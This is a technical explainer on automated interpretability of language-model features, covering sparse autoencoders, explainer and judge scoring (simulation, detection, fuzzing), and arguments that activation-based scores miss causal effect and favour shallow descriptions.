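# Why automated interpretability scores miss the difference between shallow and causally meaningful features

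## How one language model describes a feature and another grades the description

Automated interpretability methods describe in ordinary language what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One language model, the explainer, reads examples of text that activate a part of the network and writes a short description of what they share. Another language model, the judge, uses that description to predict when the part will be active on new text. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score. Researchers use these scores to decide which descriptions to trust and to compare ways of dividing a network into parts.

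The score measures only how well a description predicts the activity of part of a network. That part can be easy to predict because it tracks something as simple as a single word, and being predictable doesn't mean it has much influence on the network's output.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and then a score for every possible next token. A neuron is one unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block (also called an MLP), and its activation is a single number for each token. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers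 take as input.

Many neurons appear to respond to more than one thing. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which is the starting point of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent far more things than that. If only a few of those things are present at any moment, the model can give each one its own direction, not quite at a right angle to the rest, with only a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated things.

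This explanation is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the image model that much of the early work relied on, and blamed problems in that model's architecture and weak tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned alternatives described below. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

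Describing and grading work the same way whichever side is right. A "feature" here is any unit or direction whose activation researchers measure and describe, such as a single neuron or one element of a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features chosen out of many. The model itself stays as it was. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$:

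$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$W_E$ and $b_E$ hold numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is therefore a sum of the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant. What keeps most features at zero is a penalty in the quantity that training minimizes:

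$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the sizes of all the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

The SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) have fewer than 60 features active at a time, out of about 131,000 in one dictionary. The reconstruction is also imperfect. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the reconstructed ones, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

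Neither term of the loss involves human concepts or what the model later does with $x$. Training produces a dictionary of unlabeled directions, so somebody has to find out what each one responds to.

### From a corpus to a description

The automated method predates its use on SAEs. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The results are now dated, but the procedure lasted, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE features within months.

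Paulo and colleagues first feed the model 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. In the dictionary of 131,000, on average, 30% of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active, so there was nothing to describe for those.

Next they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens for each remaining feature. Every passage contains at least one token on which the feature is active. The description depends on whether the passages come from the strongest activations or from the whole range. They give the explainer, in their case Llama 3.1 70B, the passages with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed underneath. They instruct it to summarize the pattern briefly and to ignore uninformative examples. For a feature active on phrases like "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were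 forced to retreat", the explainer wrote that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

The researchers then give the judge this description and passages that the explainer was not shown, only some of which activate the feature. The judge predicts the feature's activations on these passages without access to the true values. The auto-interpretability score measures how closely the predictions match the activations recorded in the original run.

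Researchers automate this work because dictionaries can hold millions of features, and no team of people could read examples for each. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at about $200, but grading the descriptions costs far more. At the prices they list, judging a million descriptions on 100 passages each would cost roughly $5,900 with their detection score and $36,000 or more with simulation, the original method, even with the same open model as judge. That difference largely explains why researchers designed newer scores that give the judge such simple tasks.

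### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the judge reads the description and a passage and predicts a number for every token: how active will the feature be here? The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $p$ and the true activations $a$:

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(p, a)}{\sigma_p \, \sigma_a}$$

Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 described each feature from five of its 20 most active fragments. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on five other highly active fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no linear relation. A feature described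 as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored -0.11, so the predictions tended to be slightly lower where the actual activations were higher. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that use this kind of score.

Detection replaces the numbers with a yes-or-no question about whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues show the judge five shuffled passages at a time, and it marks each one 1 or 0 without having to say where in the passage the feature is active. In one of their sample items, the description is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A passage about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and a passage about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should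 get a 0.

In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Under the football description, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a passage about offensive line coaches is wrong, even though the passage is about football.

Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply for the same feature. Paulo and colleagues cite a description beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence, the judge could match it to the description. But linking verbs appear in nearly any English passage, so the description barely helped the judge choose between passages. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation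 scores, compared with 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69.

SAEBench uses a variant of detection in which GPT-4o-mini reads a description and labels 14 passages: two on which the feature is most active, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. The score is the share it labels correctly. If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answered "no" would label 10 of 14 correctly and score 0.71. The same judge would score 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.51 for random descriptions, compared with about 0.75 for the real descriptions of trained features. A SAEBench accuracy of 0.75 is therefore not equivalent to a detection score of 0.75.

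### Reading an accuracy of 0.90

Suppose a judge gets 100 new passages, of which 50 activate a feature and 50 do not. It says "yes" to 45 of the activating passages (hits) and to 5 of the others (false alarms). It has then also missed 5 activating passages and correctly rejected 45, so:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{45 + 45}{100} = 0.90$$

The score on this test shows that the description contains information about when the feature is active, since chance would have given about 0.50. With only 100 passages, the sampling error is around three percentage points, which is too small to plausibly explain the difference.

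If the judge's error rates stayed the same, far fewer than nine in ten of its "yes" answers would be right on ordinary text. Half of the test passages activated the feature, but according to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. If 100 out of 100,000 ordinary passages activate the feature, the judge would correctly answer "yes" for 90 of them. It would also wrongly answer "yes" for 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 passages. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,080 "yes" answers would be correct.

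The false-alarm rate depends on which non-activating passages the test includes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of neurons in a current open model let a judge predict firing with 95% accuracy "vs random text". This is far better than the poor fits of 2023, but using random text makes the test easy. If a feature is active on the word "bank" only when it means a riverside, random passages will seldom contain the word in any sense, so the description "the word bank" will score nearly as well as the correct one.

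Detection also ignores how strongly the feature is active, so a score of 0.90 doesn't reflect it. The score gives no information about what the model does with the feature either, because no one changes the feature during the test and looks at the output.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation is one of two basic ways researchers change a feature's activation. It sets the activation to zero while the model processes a text, without changing the text. The difference in the output shows what the feature contributed on that text.

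Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, usually multiplied by a chosen strength. The change in output shows what the feature can cause the model to do, including on texts where the feature would not have been active.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated an SAE feature that is active on certain apostrophes. This mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons for steering in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so the vector can serve as a steering direction without further training. In their tests, these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

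Simulation, detection and fuzzing involve neither operation, although Paulo and colleagues also propose a separate intervention score that does. OpenAI acknowledged the gap at the outset, using the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and "activates on periods" would be accurate either way. Shone and Dunlap found a real neuron with the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. It pushes the model toward the word "John", whether the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

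## Shallow, abstract, learned and causal: four properties a feature can have

When researchers call a feature interpretable, they may mean that it is easy to describe, that it is abstract, that training produced it, or that it affects what the model does. Each property needs its own test. A high auto-interpretability score is direct evidence only that the feature is easy to describe.

### Four tests

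A feature is easy to describe if a short description predicts when it is active. Simulation, detection and fuzzing measure how well a description predicts activation, but not how short it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that if descriptions were judged on accuracy alone, the best description of any feature would be "the inputs that activate this feature". A useful description must also be simple, and they concede that simplicity is harder to formalize.

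An abstract feature responds to one meaning across inputs that differ on the surface. Feldhus and Kopf describe a range of concepts that runs from words starting with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. Researchers can test for abstraction by changing the wording or language to see whether the feature stays active, then keeping the words but changing their meaning to see whether it stops. Token entropy, which measures how evenly a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, is a proxy that takes less work. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that comes close to passing the test. It is active on "added", "append" and "bolt on", and on words for adding in other languages, but not on neighboring ideas such as "extra".

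Abstract features aren't necessarily easier to describe. In the same study, features in the model's earliest layer often tracked pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, and they had the most accurate activation descriptions. They activated on 96% of the sentences written to activate them and stayed inactive on 96% of the near misses. In layer 18, where many features had a deeper meaning, the figures were 90% and 91%.

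Finding out whether training produced a feature requires a comparison with a null model, a deliberately random version of the network or the dictionary. If the same procedure finds an equally good feature there, training was not needed. A language model with random weights, for example, still turns each token into a vector, which is random but the same every time. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a feature whose direction is close to the vector for "bank" will be strongly active on "bank" and hardly at all on other tokens. "The word 'bank'" would be an excellent description of this feature, even though training did not produce it.

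The causal effect of a feature is the change in the model's output when researchers change the feature and keep the rest of the input the same. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ its activation, and $f$ the part of the model that comes after the SAE. On a given text, the effect of ablating the feature is:

$$\Delta_j = f(\hat{x} - h_j d_j) - f(\hat{x})$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ rather than the original activation $x$, so that the SAE's reconstruction error does not count toward the feature's effect.

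A feature can be shallow and still have a large effect. In an image classifier trained only to tell cardinals from blue jays, a feature that is active on red could determine nearly every answer.

Conversely, the "adding" feature could in principle have no effect at all, if no later layer used its direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a definition that covers this case. For a set of activations $X$, the "behavioral null-space" of $f$ is:

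$$\mathcal{N}(f, X) = \{v : f(x + v) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

If a feature's direction stays in this set at every strength the feature reaches, adding or removing the feature has no effect, however well a description fits it. A causal effect doesn't prove that a feature was learned, since the "bank" feature in the random network may well have one. Ablating it changes the vector that later layers work on, and so changes the network's output, even though that output is meaningless.

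### What activates a feature and what it does

Liu, Li and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" when researchers amplify it. Its input meaning is "cats" and its output meaning is "affectionate words". Someone who knew only the input meaning might expect amplifying the feature to make the model talk about cats.

Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the tokens that activate a feature can differ from the tokens it promotes, because the encoder determines when the feature is active and the decoder determines which direction it adds. The SAE's training does not require the two sets of tokens to be similar. Later layers also transform what the decoder adds before it reaches the output.

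In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that the two kinds of meaning mostly appear in different layers. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input vectors for tokens, and its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score next tokens. In the first layers, many features matched a coherent group of input tokens and almost none matched a coherent group of output tokens. After the first third of the model, almost no features matched input tokens, and by the last layer more than half matched a coherent group of output tokens. They also found features that steer attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on other positions in the text. Such a feature can have a precise function without matching any recognizable input or output token.

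Even when a feature's decoder direction is right, the encoder can fail to activate the feature when its concept is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked at SAE features whose directions closely matched those of known concepts. Of these features, 9% in a well-trained SAE and 77% in a degraded one were never active when the concept was present.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that, when activated, makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts on which it is active are hard to describe simply. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The feature tends to be active where the next word is likely to concern reputation. To characterize all those places, an explainer would have to reproduce much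 of the model's own computation, whereas it can describe the effect just by identifying a theme in the output. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature. A researcher who kept only features with high detection scores would probably discard it.

### Equivalent, Shift and Break

To measure how often a feature's input and output meanings differ, Liu, Li and colleagues sampled 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. An AI agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro described both meanings for each feature, tested the descriptions and revised them for up to ten rounds. An input description passed if at least 80% of the sentences that should activate the feature did so and at least 80% of the near misses did not. An output description passed if it covered enough of the rise in next-token scores when the agent amplified the feature. Both descriptions passed for 215 of the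 250 features. A language model then sorted these features into three groups, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

| Relation | How the two meanings compare | Active on | Promotes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same core concept | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" | 63 (29.3%) |
| Shift | Different concepts with a supported link | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" | 137 (63.7%) |
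| Break | No established link | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" | 15 (7.0%) |

Shift and Break together make up 70.7% of the 215 features with reliable descriptions at both ends. The other 35 of the 250 were left out, and a feature with no simple trigger, like the "reputation" one, would probably be among them. Leaving them out cannot have created the majority, because features with different meanings would make up 61% of the full sample even if all 35 were Equivalent, and 75% if none were.

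The revision process probably distorted the split between Shift and Break. Along with the two descriptions, the agent wrote an account of how they connect, and it kept revising until a judge rated the connection at least 4 out of 5, progress stalled or the rounds ran out. This favors pairs of descriptions that have a link, so 7% probably underestimates the share of Breaks. The model that assigned the labels also had the judge's rating as input. Of the 215 features, 15 failed on that rating, the same number as were labeled Break, so the label may largely repeat the rating.

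Equivalent and Shift can be hard to tell apart. Under the labeling instructions, a broad shared topic was not enough for Equivalent. A feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counted as a Shift, though another reader might label both its input and output "legislation". Two of the researchers independently labeled 40 features and agreed on 70% of them. The study supports the claim that most of these features differ in meaning between input and output better than it supports any exact percentage.

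It also doesn't show that the feature has much effect on the model's output. The output test divides by the total rise in next-token scores, so a feature that barely raises those scores can pass as easily as one that raises them a lot.

### What "causally meaningful" should require

Almost any change to a model's activations alters its output a little, so an effect has to be larger than some baseline to count. Liu and Deng ablated features with a coherent output meaning and compared each with another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Ablating the tested feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Ablating the comparison feature changed that token's score by a median of 0.02 to 0.13, so the effect is specific to the tested feature.

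The description should also predict the feature's effect. For the cat feature, "cats" doesn't predict which words become more likely, but "makes affectionate words more likely when the text mentions cats" does. Makelov and colleagues test control separately, by checking whether changing a few features produces a chosen change in the output. Control might work even with features that nobody can describe. In their experiments, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The SAEs found interpretable features, but those features controlled the model less well than features the researchers had built from labeled examples.

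A feature's effect can be predictable even if it varies between contexts. Hoang and colleagues ablated each feature in many contexts and checked whether the next-token scores always moved in the same direction. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of 10,632 across three SAEs showed this pattern. Among features involved in tasks like copying a word from earlier in the prompt, 3 of 239 did. The low count makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should promote a different word in each. Someone could predict both effects from a description such as "helps repeat the earlier word", but not from a fixed list of promoted tokens.

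Finally, the effect should appear when the feature and the activations around it stay within their normal range. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Paulo and colleagues observe that a strong enough intervention can force the same output whatever the prompt, and such an effect is trivial to describe. Less obviously, unusual activations may trigger parts of the network that ordinary text leaves inactive, so the output may confirm a researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built small artificial examples in which this happens. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), how often it happens in practice is disputed.

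An activation can be abnormal even when each of its coordinates is within its usual limits. Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centered at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, well outside the disc.

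Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares both the direction and the length of the activation vector, judging the differences against the variation across 3,000 trials. It also reports that the same interventions one token later shifted the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would explain poorly. Leaving the normal range is not always harmful, since a shift within the null-space changes nothing. But a steering effect that appears only outside that range is evidence of what a feature could do, and reveals little about its role on ordinary text.

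### Features that matter only together

Some features may fail all these tests alone and still matter in combination. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ both support an output $y$, which cannot rise above 1:

$$y = \min(1, a + b)$$

When both features are at 1, ablating either one leaves $y$ at 1, so a researcher testing them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both takes $y$ to 0. The reverse problem arises when the output needs both features, as in $y = a \times b$. Ablating either one then takes $y$ to 0, but raising only one does nothing on a text where both are at 0.

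*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore recommends both removing components where they are active and adding them where they are inactive. In the example with $\min$, raising one feature from 0 to 1 on a text where both are inactive also raises $y$ from 0 to 1, which reveals the effect that ablation missed.

Language models contain backup components that take over when researchers ablate the main one. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in large language models where two components were both active and each was sufficient alone. Mueller also noted that effects usually add up, so ablating any one component has a measurable effect. But Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs tend to split a binary distinction over many features, so ablating one of those features may have little effect even if the distinction is important.

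Hoang and colleagues show how large a joint effect can be. In one of their tasks, the model has to apply made-up rules, such as that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". They selected nine SAE features that were active on nearly all examples. Ablating them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence about the set, but it doesn't establish that each feature is necessary or that the description of any one feature is right.

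Testing every combination of features is impractical. With 60 features active on a passage, there are 1,770 pairs and more than a billion billion possible sets. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. If a feature has an effect only when certain others are also removed, the causal claim is about the group, and a description should have to predict what happens when researchers change the whole group.

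## Why a score built on activations misses causal effect and rewards simple descriptions

A feature with no causal effect can have a high auto-interpretability score because the score is built on activations, whichever model or judge researchers use. Simple descriptions can also score well when they are wrong, because the usual tests rarely include texts on which those descriptions would fail.

### Cutting a feature's later connections

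The argument about causal effect has three premises:

1. The score depends only on a feature's activations on a set of texts and on what the judge predicts from the description.
2. The activations on a given text depend only on the layers up to the feature's own.
3. The feature's effect depends on the layers after it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) supports the first premise. It rewrites the evaluation methods of 19 studies in a single form, $s(a, c)$, where $a$ lists the feature's activations on the test inputs and $c$ lists how strongly the described concept is present in each input. Simulation is one of these methods. Detection and fuzzing fit the same form, with the judge's yes-or-no answers as $c$. The formula does not include the model's output.

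The second premise holds because each layer of a language model uses only what earlier layers computed, even when attention draws on other positions in the text. Later layers could affect the activations only by generating text that the model then reads, but researchers choose the test passages in advance.

Now suppose someone edits the model so that nothing after the feature's layer can respond to the feature. As before, let $d_j$ be the feature's direction, $h_j$ its activation and $f$ the part of the model after the SAE. The matrix

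$$P = I - \frac{d_j d_j^\top}{\|d_j\|^2}$$

removes whatever part of a vector lies along $d_j$, so $P d_j = 0$. The edit replaces $f(x)$ with $g(x) = f(Px)$. Ablating the feature then changes the output by

$$g(\hat{x} - h_j d_j) - g(\hat{x}) = f(P\hat{x}) - f(P\hat{x}) = 0$$

on every text, and steering with it does nothing at any strength. For a single neuron the edit is simpler still: set all its outgoing weights to zero. Either way the earlier layers stay as they were, so the feature is active on the same tokens at the same strengths. The explainer sees the same examples, the judge gets the same passages, and the score does not change.

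The edit may damage the model, since other features can have components along $d_j$. This damage doesn't affect the argument, which requires only two networks in which the same feature has the same score but different effects. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by ten would produce a third such network.

So the score does not determine the effect, though the two may still be correlated in trained models. Researchers have to measure whether high-scoring features tend to have larger effects, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) does for steering.

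### Does training keep only what the model uses?

One might object that the edited network is artificial. Training changes a model's weights to improve its predictions, and a direction that no later layer used would not improve them, so perhaps every direction that remains after training affects the model's output.

A neuron with a clear learned pattern probably had some effect on the model's output at some stage of training, because training adjusts a neuron's incoming weights only through that effect. A neuron whose outgoing weights were always zero would never learn to respond to anything in particular. But the size of a neuron's effect need not match how easy its pattern is to describe.

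The objection is weaker for SAE features, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes as learned approximations of a model rather than parts of it. An SAE lowers its reconstruction error by representing directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. It can also reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the underlying features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026), three of the four SAE designs tested on artificial data with known features explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

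In real models too, a direction can have high variance without helping the model predict text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, took the direction with the second-largest variance in a middle layer and replaced each activation's value along it with the average. They then measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose from 3.929 to 4.219 in GPT-2, so that model uses the direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B it barely changed, from 2.578 to 2.575, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell from 2.759 to 2.665. High variance therefore didn't show that a model used the direction on this text, though the direction might matter on other kinds of text.

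Delisle and Tan also compared 100 random active features with the 100 features that did the most damage when ablated. Two open models wrote the descriptions and judged each other's. The score was the chance that the judge would rank an activating passage above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. In six of the eight models studied, the most damaging features scored lower than the random ones, whichever model wrote the descriptions. The gap was widest in GPT-2, where the most damaging features scored 0.470 and the random ones 0.753. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most damaging features scored higher.

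Much of the gap came from how the SAEs represented a single direction that held most of the variance in the affected models. Each SAE reconstructed this direction from dozens of features that partly cancelled one another out, so ablating any one of them disrupted the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with that direction removed, the GPT-2 scores were 0.727 and 0.757. The relation between score and effect therefore varied with the model and how the SAE was trained, which gives little reason to assume that one implies the other.

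### The word "bank"

The second problem is that random passages make a test easy, as the word "bank" has already illustrated. To put numbers on it, suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in the financial sense, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'bank'". The test has 50 activating passages and 50 others. A judge that follows the description will say "yes" to every passage containing the word, so it gets all 50 activating passages right. If a share $q$ of the other passages contain "bank", then

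$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{50 + 50(1 - q)}{100} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If the other passages are random and one in a thousand contains "bank", the expected accuracy is 0.9995. In about 95% of such tests, none of the 50 passages will contain the word ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$), and the wrong description will score exactly 1. If all 50 other passages are about river banks, $q$ is 1 and the accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing.

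The correct description, "'bank' in the financial sense", would score 1 on both tests, so it would beat the wrong description by an average of 0.0005 on random passages and by 0.5 on river-bank passages. A researcher would need about 1,000 random passages to expect one that contains "bank".

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. They suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate features with similar directions.

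Delisle and Tan ran such a test, replacing the random passages with ones on which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. The average score of randomly chosen features fell in all eight models, by 0.04 to 0.16. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.833 to 0.675 with one of the two judges. Some of this drop may come from the features rather than the descriptions, since a feature can fail to activate on a passage that contains its concept.

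Random passages most favor descriptions of surface properties, because a judge can spot a word with near certainty. Suppose the explainer correctly describes another feature as active on sarcastic praise. If the judge recognizes 80% of the sarcastic passages and wrongly says "yes" to 10% of the rest, the accuracy is 0.85. Ranking by score would put the wrong description of the "bank" feature well above the right description of the sarcasm feature.

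The opposite error occurs when a shallow feature scores well with an abstract description because random text rarely matches that description. For example, a feature might be active only on the word "touchdown" but be described as "American football". Nearly every activating passage will be about football. If only one random passage in a hundred is about football, the accuracy will be close to 0.995.

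### Doubling the labels

The "bank" description is too broad because it covers every case that activates the feature, plus others that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues built a sanity check for this kind of error and tried it on 18 metrics. Their extra labels test takes the correct concept's labels and adds positive labels to other inputs at random until the number of positive labels doubles. Their missing labels test removes half the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change.

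The arithmetic shows why some metrics barely respond. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, doubling the labels of a perfect description still catches every activating input, but only half of the labeled inputs now activate the feature. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on all others:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{p}{2(1 - p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$ this is 0.9995, the same as for "bank". The F1 score instead combines recall, the share of activating inputs that the description catches, with precision, the share of inputs it picks out that really activate the feature:

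$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

F1 drops by a third no matter how rare the feature is, because its calculation excludes the thousands of inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the feature.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on units from vision and language models and counted how often each metric fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added |
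|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Detection with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages measures balanced accuracy. Simulation normally uses a top-and-random sample, which mixes strongly activating passages with random ones. Correlation passes when computed on all inputs but fails on this sample, because the sample seldom includes the inputs on which an overly broad description is wrong. In simulated cases where the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall was sensitive to the extra labels, but most SAE features are far rarer than that.

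The choice of inputs also mattered for units whose function was known, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier. The researchers measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 over all inputs, the highest of any metric, but only 0.66 on the top-and-random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden features may behave differently.

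Labeling every input is expensive, so they suggest oversampling strong activations and correcting for it when calculating the score. The correction can give more weight to false alarms in the sample, but it can't add ones the sample missed. A sample of 50 random passages would usually contain no "bank" passage to reweight.

Better sampling and an F1 score would show that the description of the "bank" feature is wrong, but they would not detect the severed connection, because F1 also depends only on activations and the description.

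### Strong activations and short descriptions

Before automated descriptions existed, researchers often interpreted neurons by reading the inputs that activated them most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this could mislead researchers studying BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that most activated one neuron asked about the meaning of songs when drawn from questions on the website Quora, but described historical events, often opening with a date, when drawn from Wikipedia. Its top sentences from novels fitted neither pattern. Across four text collections, the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

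Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Random directions show patterns this often partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that pattern everywhere.

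Automated interpretability work still often uses strongly activating examples. SAEBench shows the explainer 15 passages, ten of which come from the feature's highest activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the explainer the ten highest-activating sentences. Its detection test uses ten random non-activating sentences, a sample small enough to add noise of its own.

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations with descriptions based on its whole range of activations. From the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When the examples came from the whole range, the description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrower description scored 0.74 on detection and the broader one 0.93. The feature probably tracks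 a string of letters, at least in part, although its strongest examples suggested an abstract idea.

Including weak activations can also make the explainer's descriptions worse. For a feature related to food, often leftovers, the description based on strong examples scored 0.89. With examples from the whole range, the explainer produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54. Over more than 500 features, though, sampling evenly across activation levels gave slightly higher median scores than using top examples, with 0.74 compared with 0.72 on detection and 0.77 compared with 0.73 on fuzzing. Descriptions based on top examples also lost accuracy faster as activations got weaker. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test containing only strong activations would have missed this difference.

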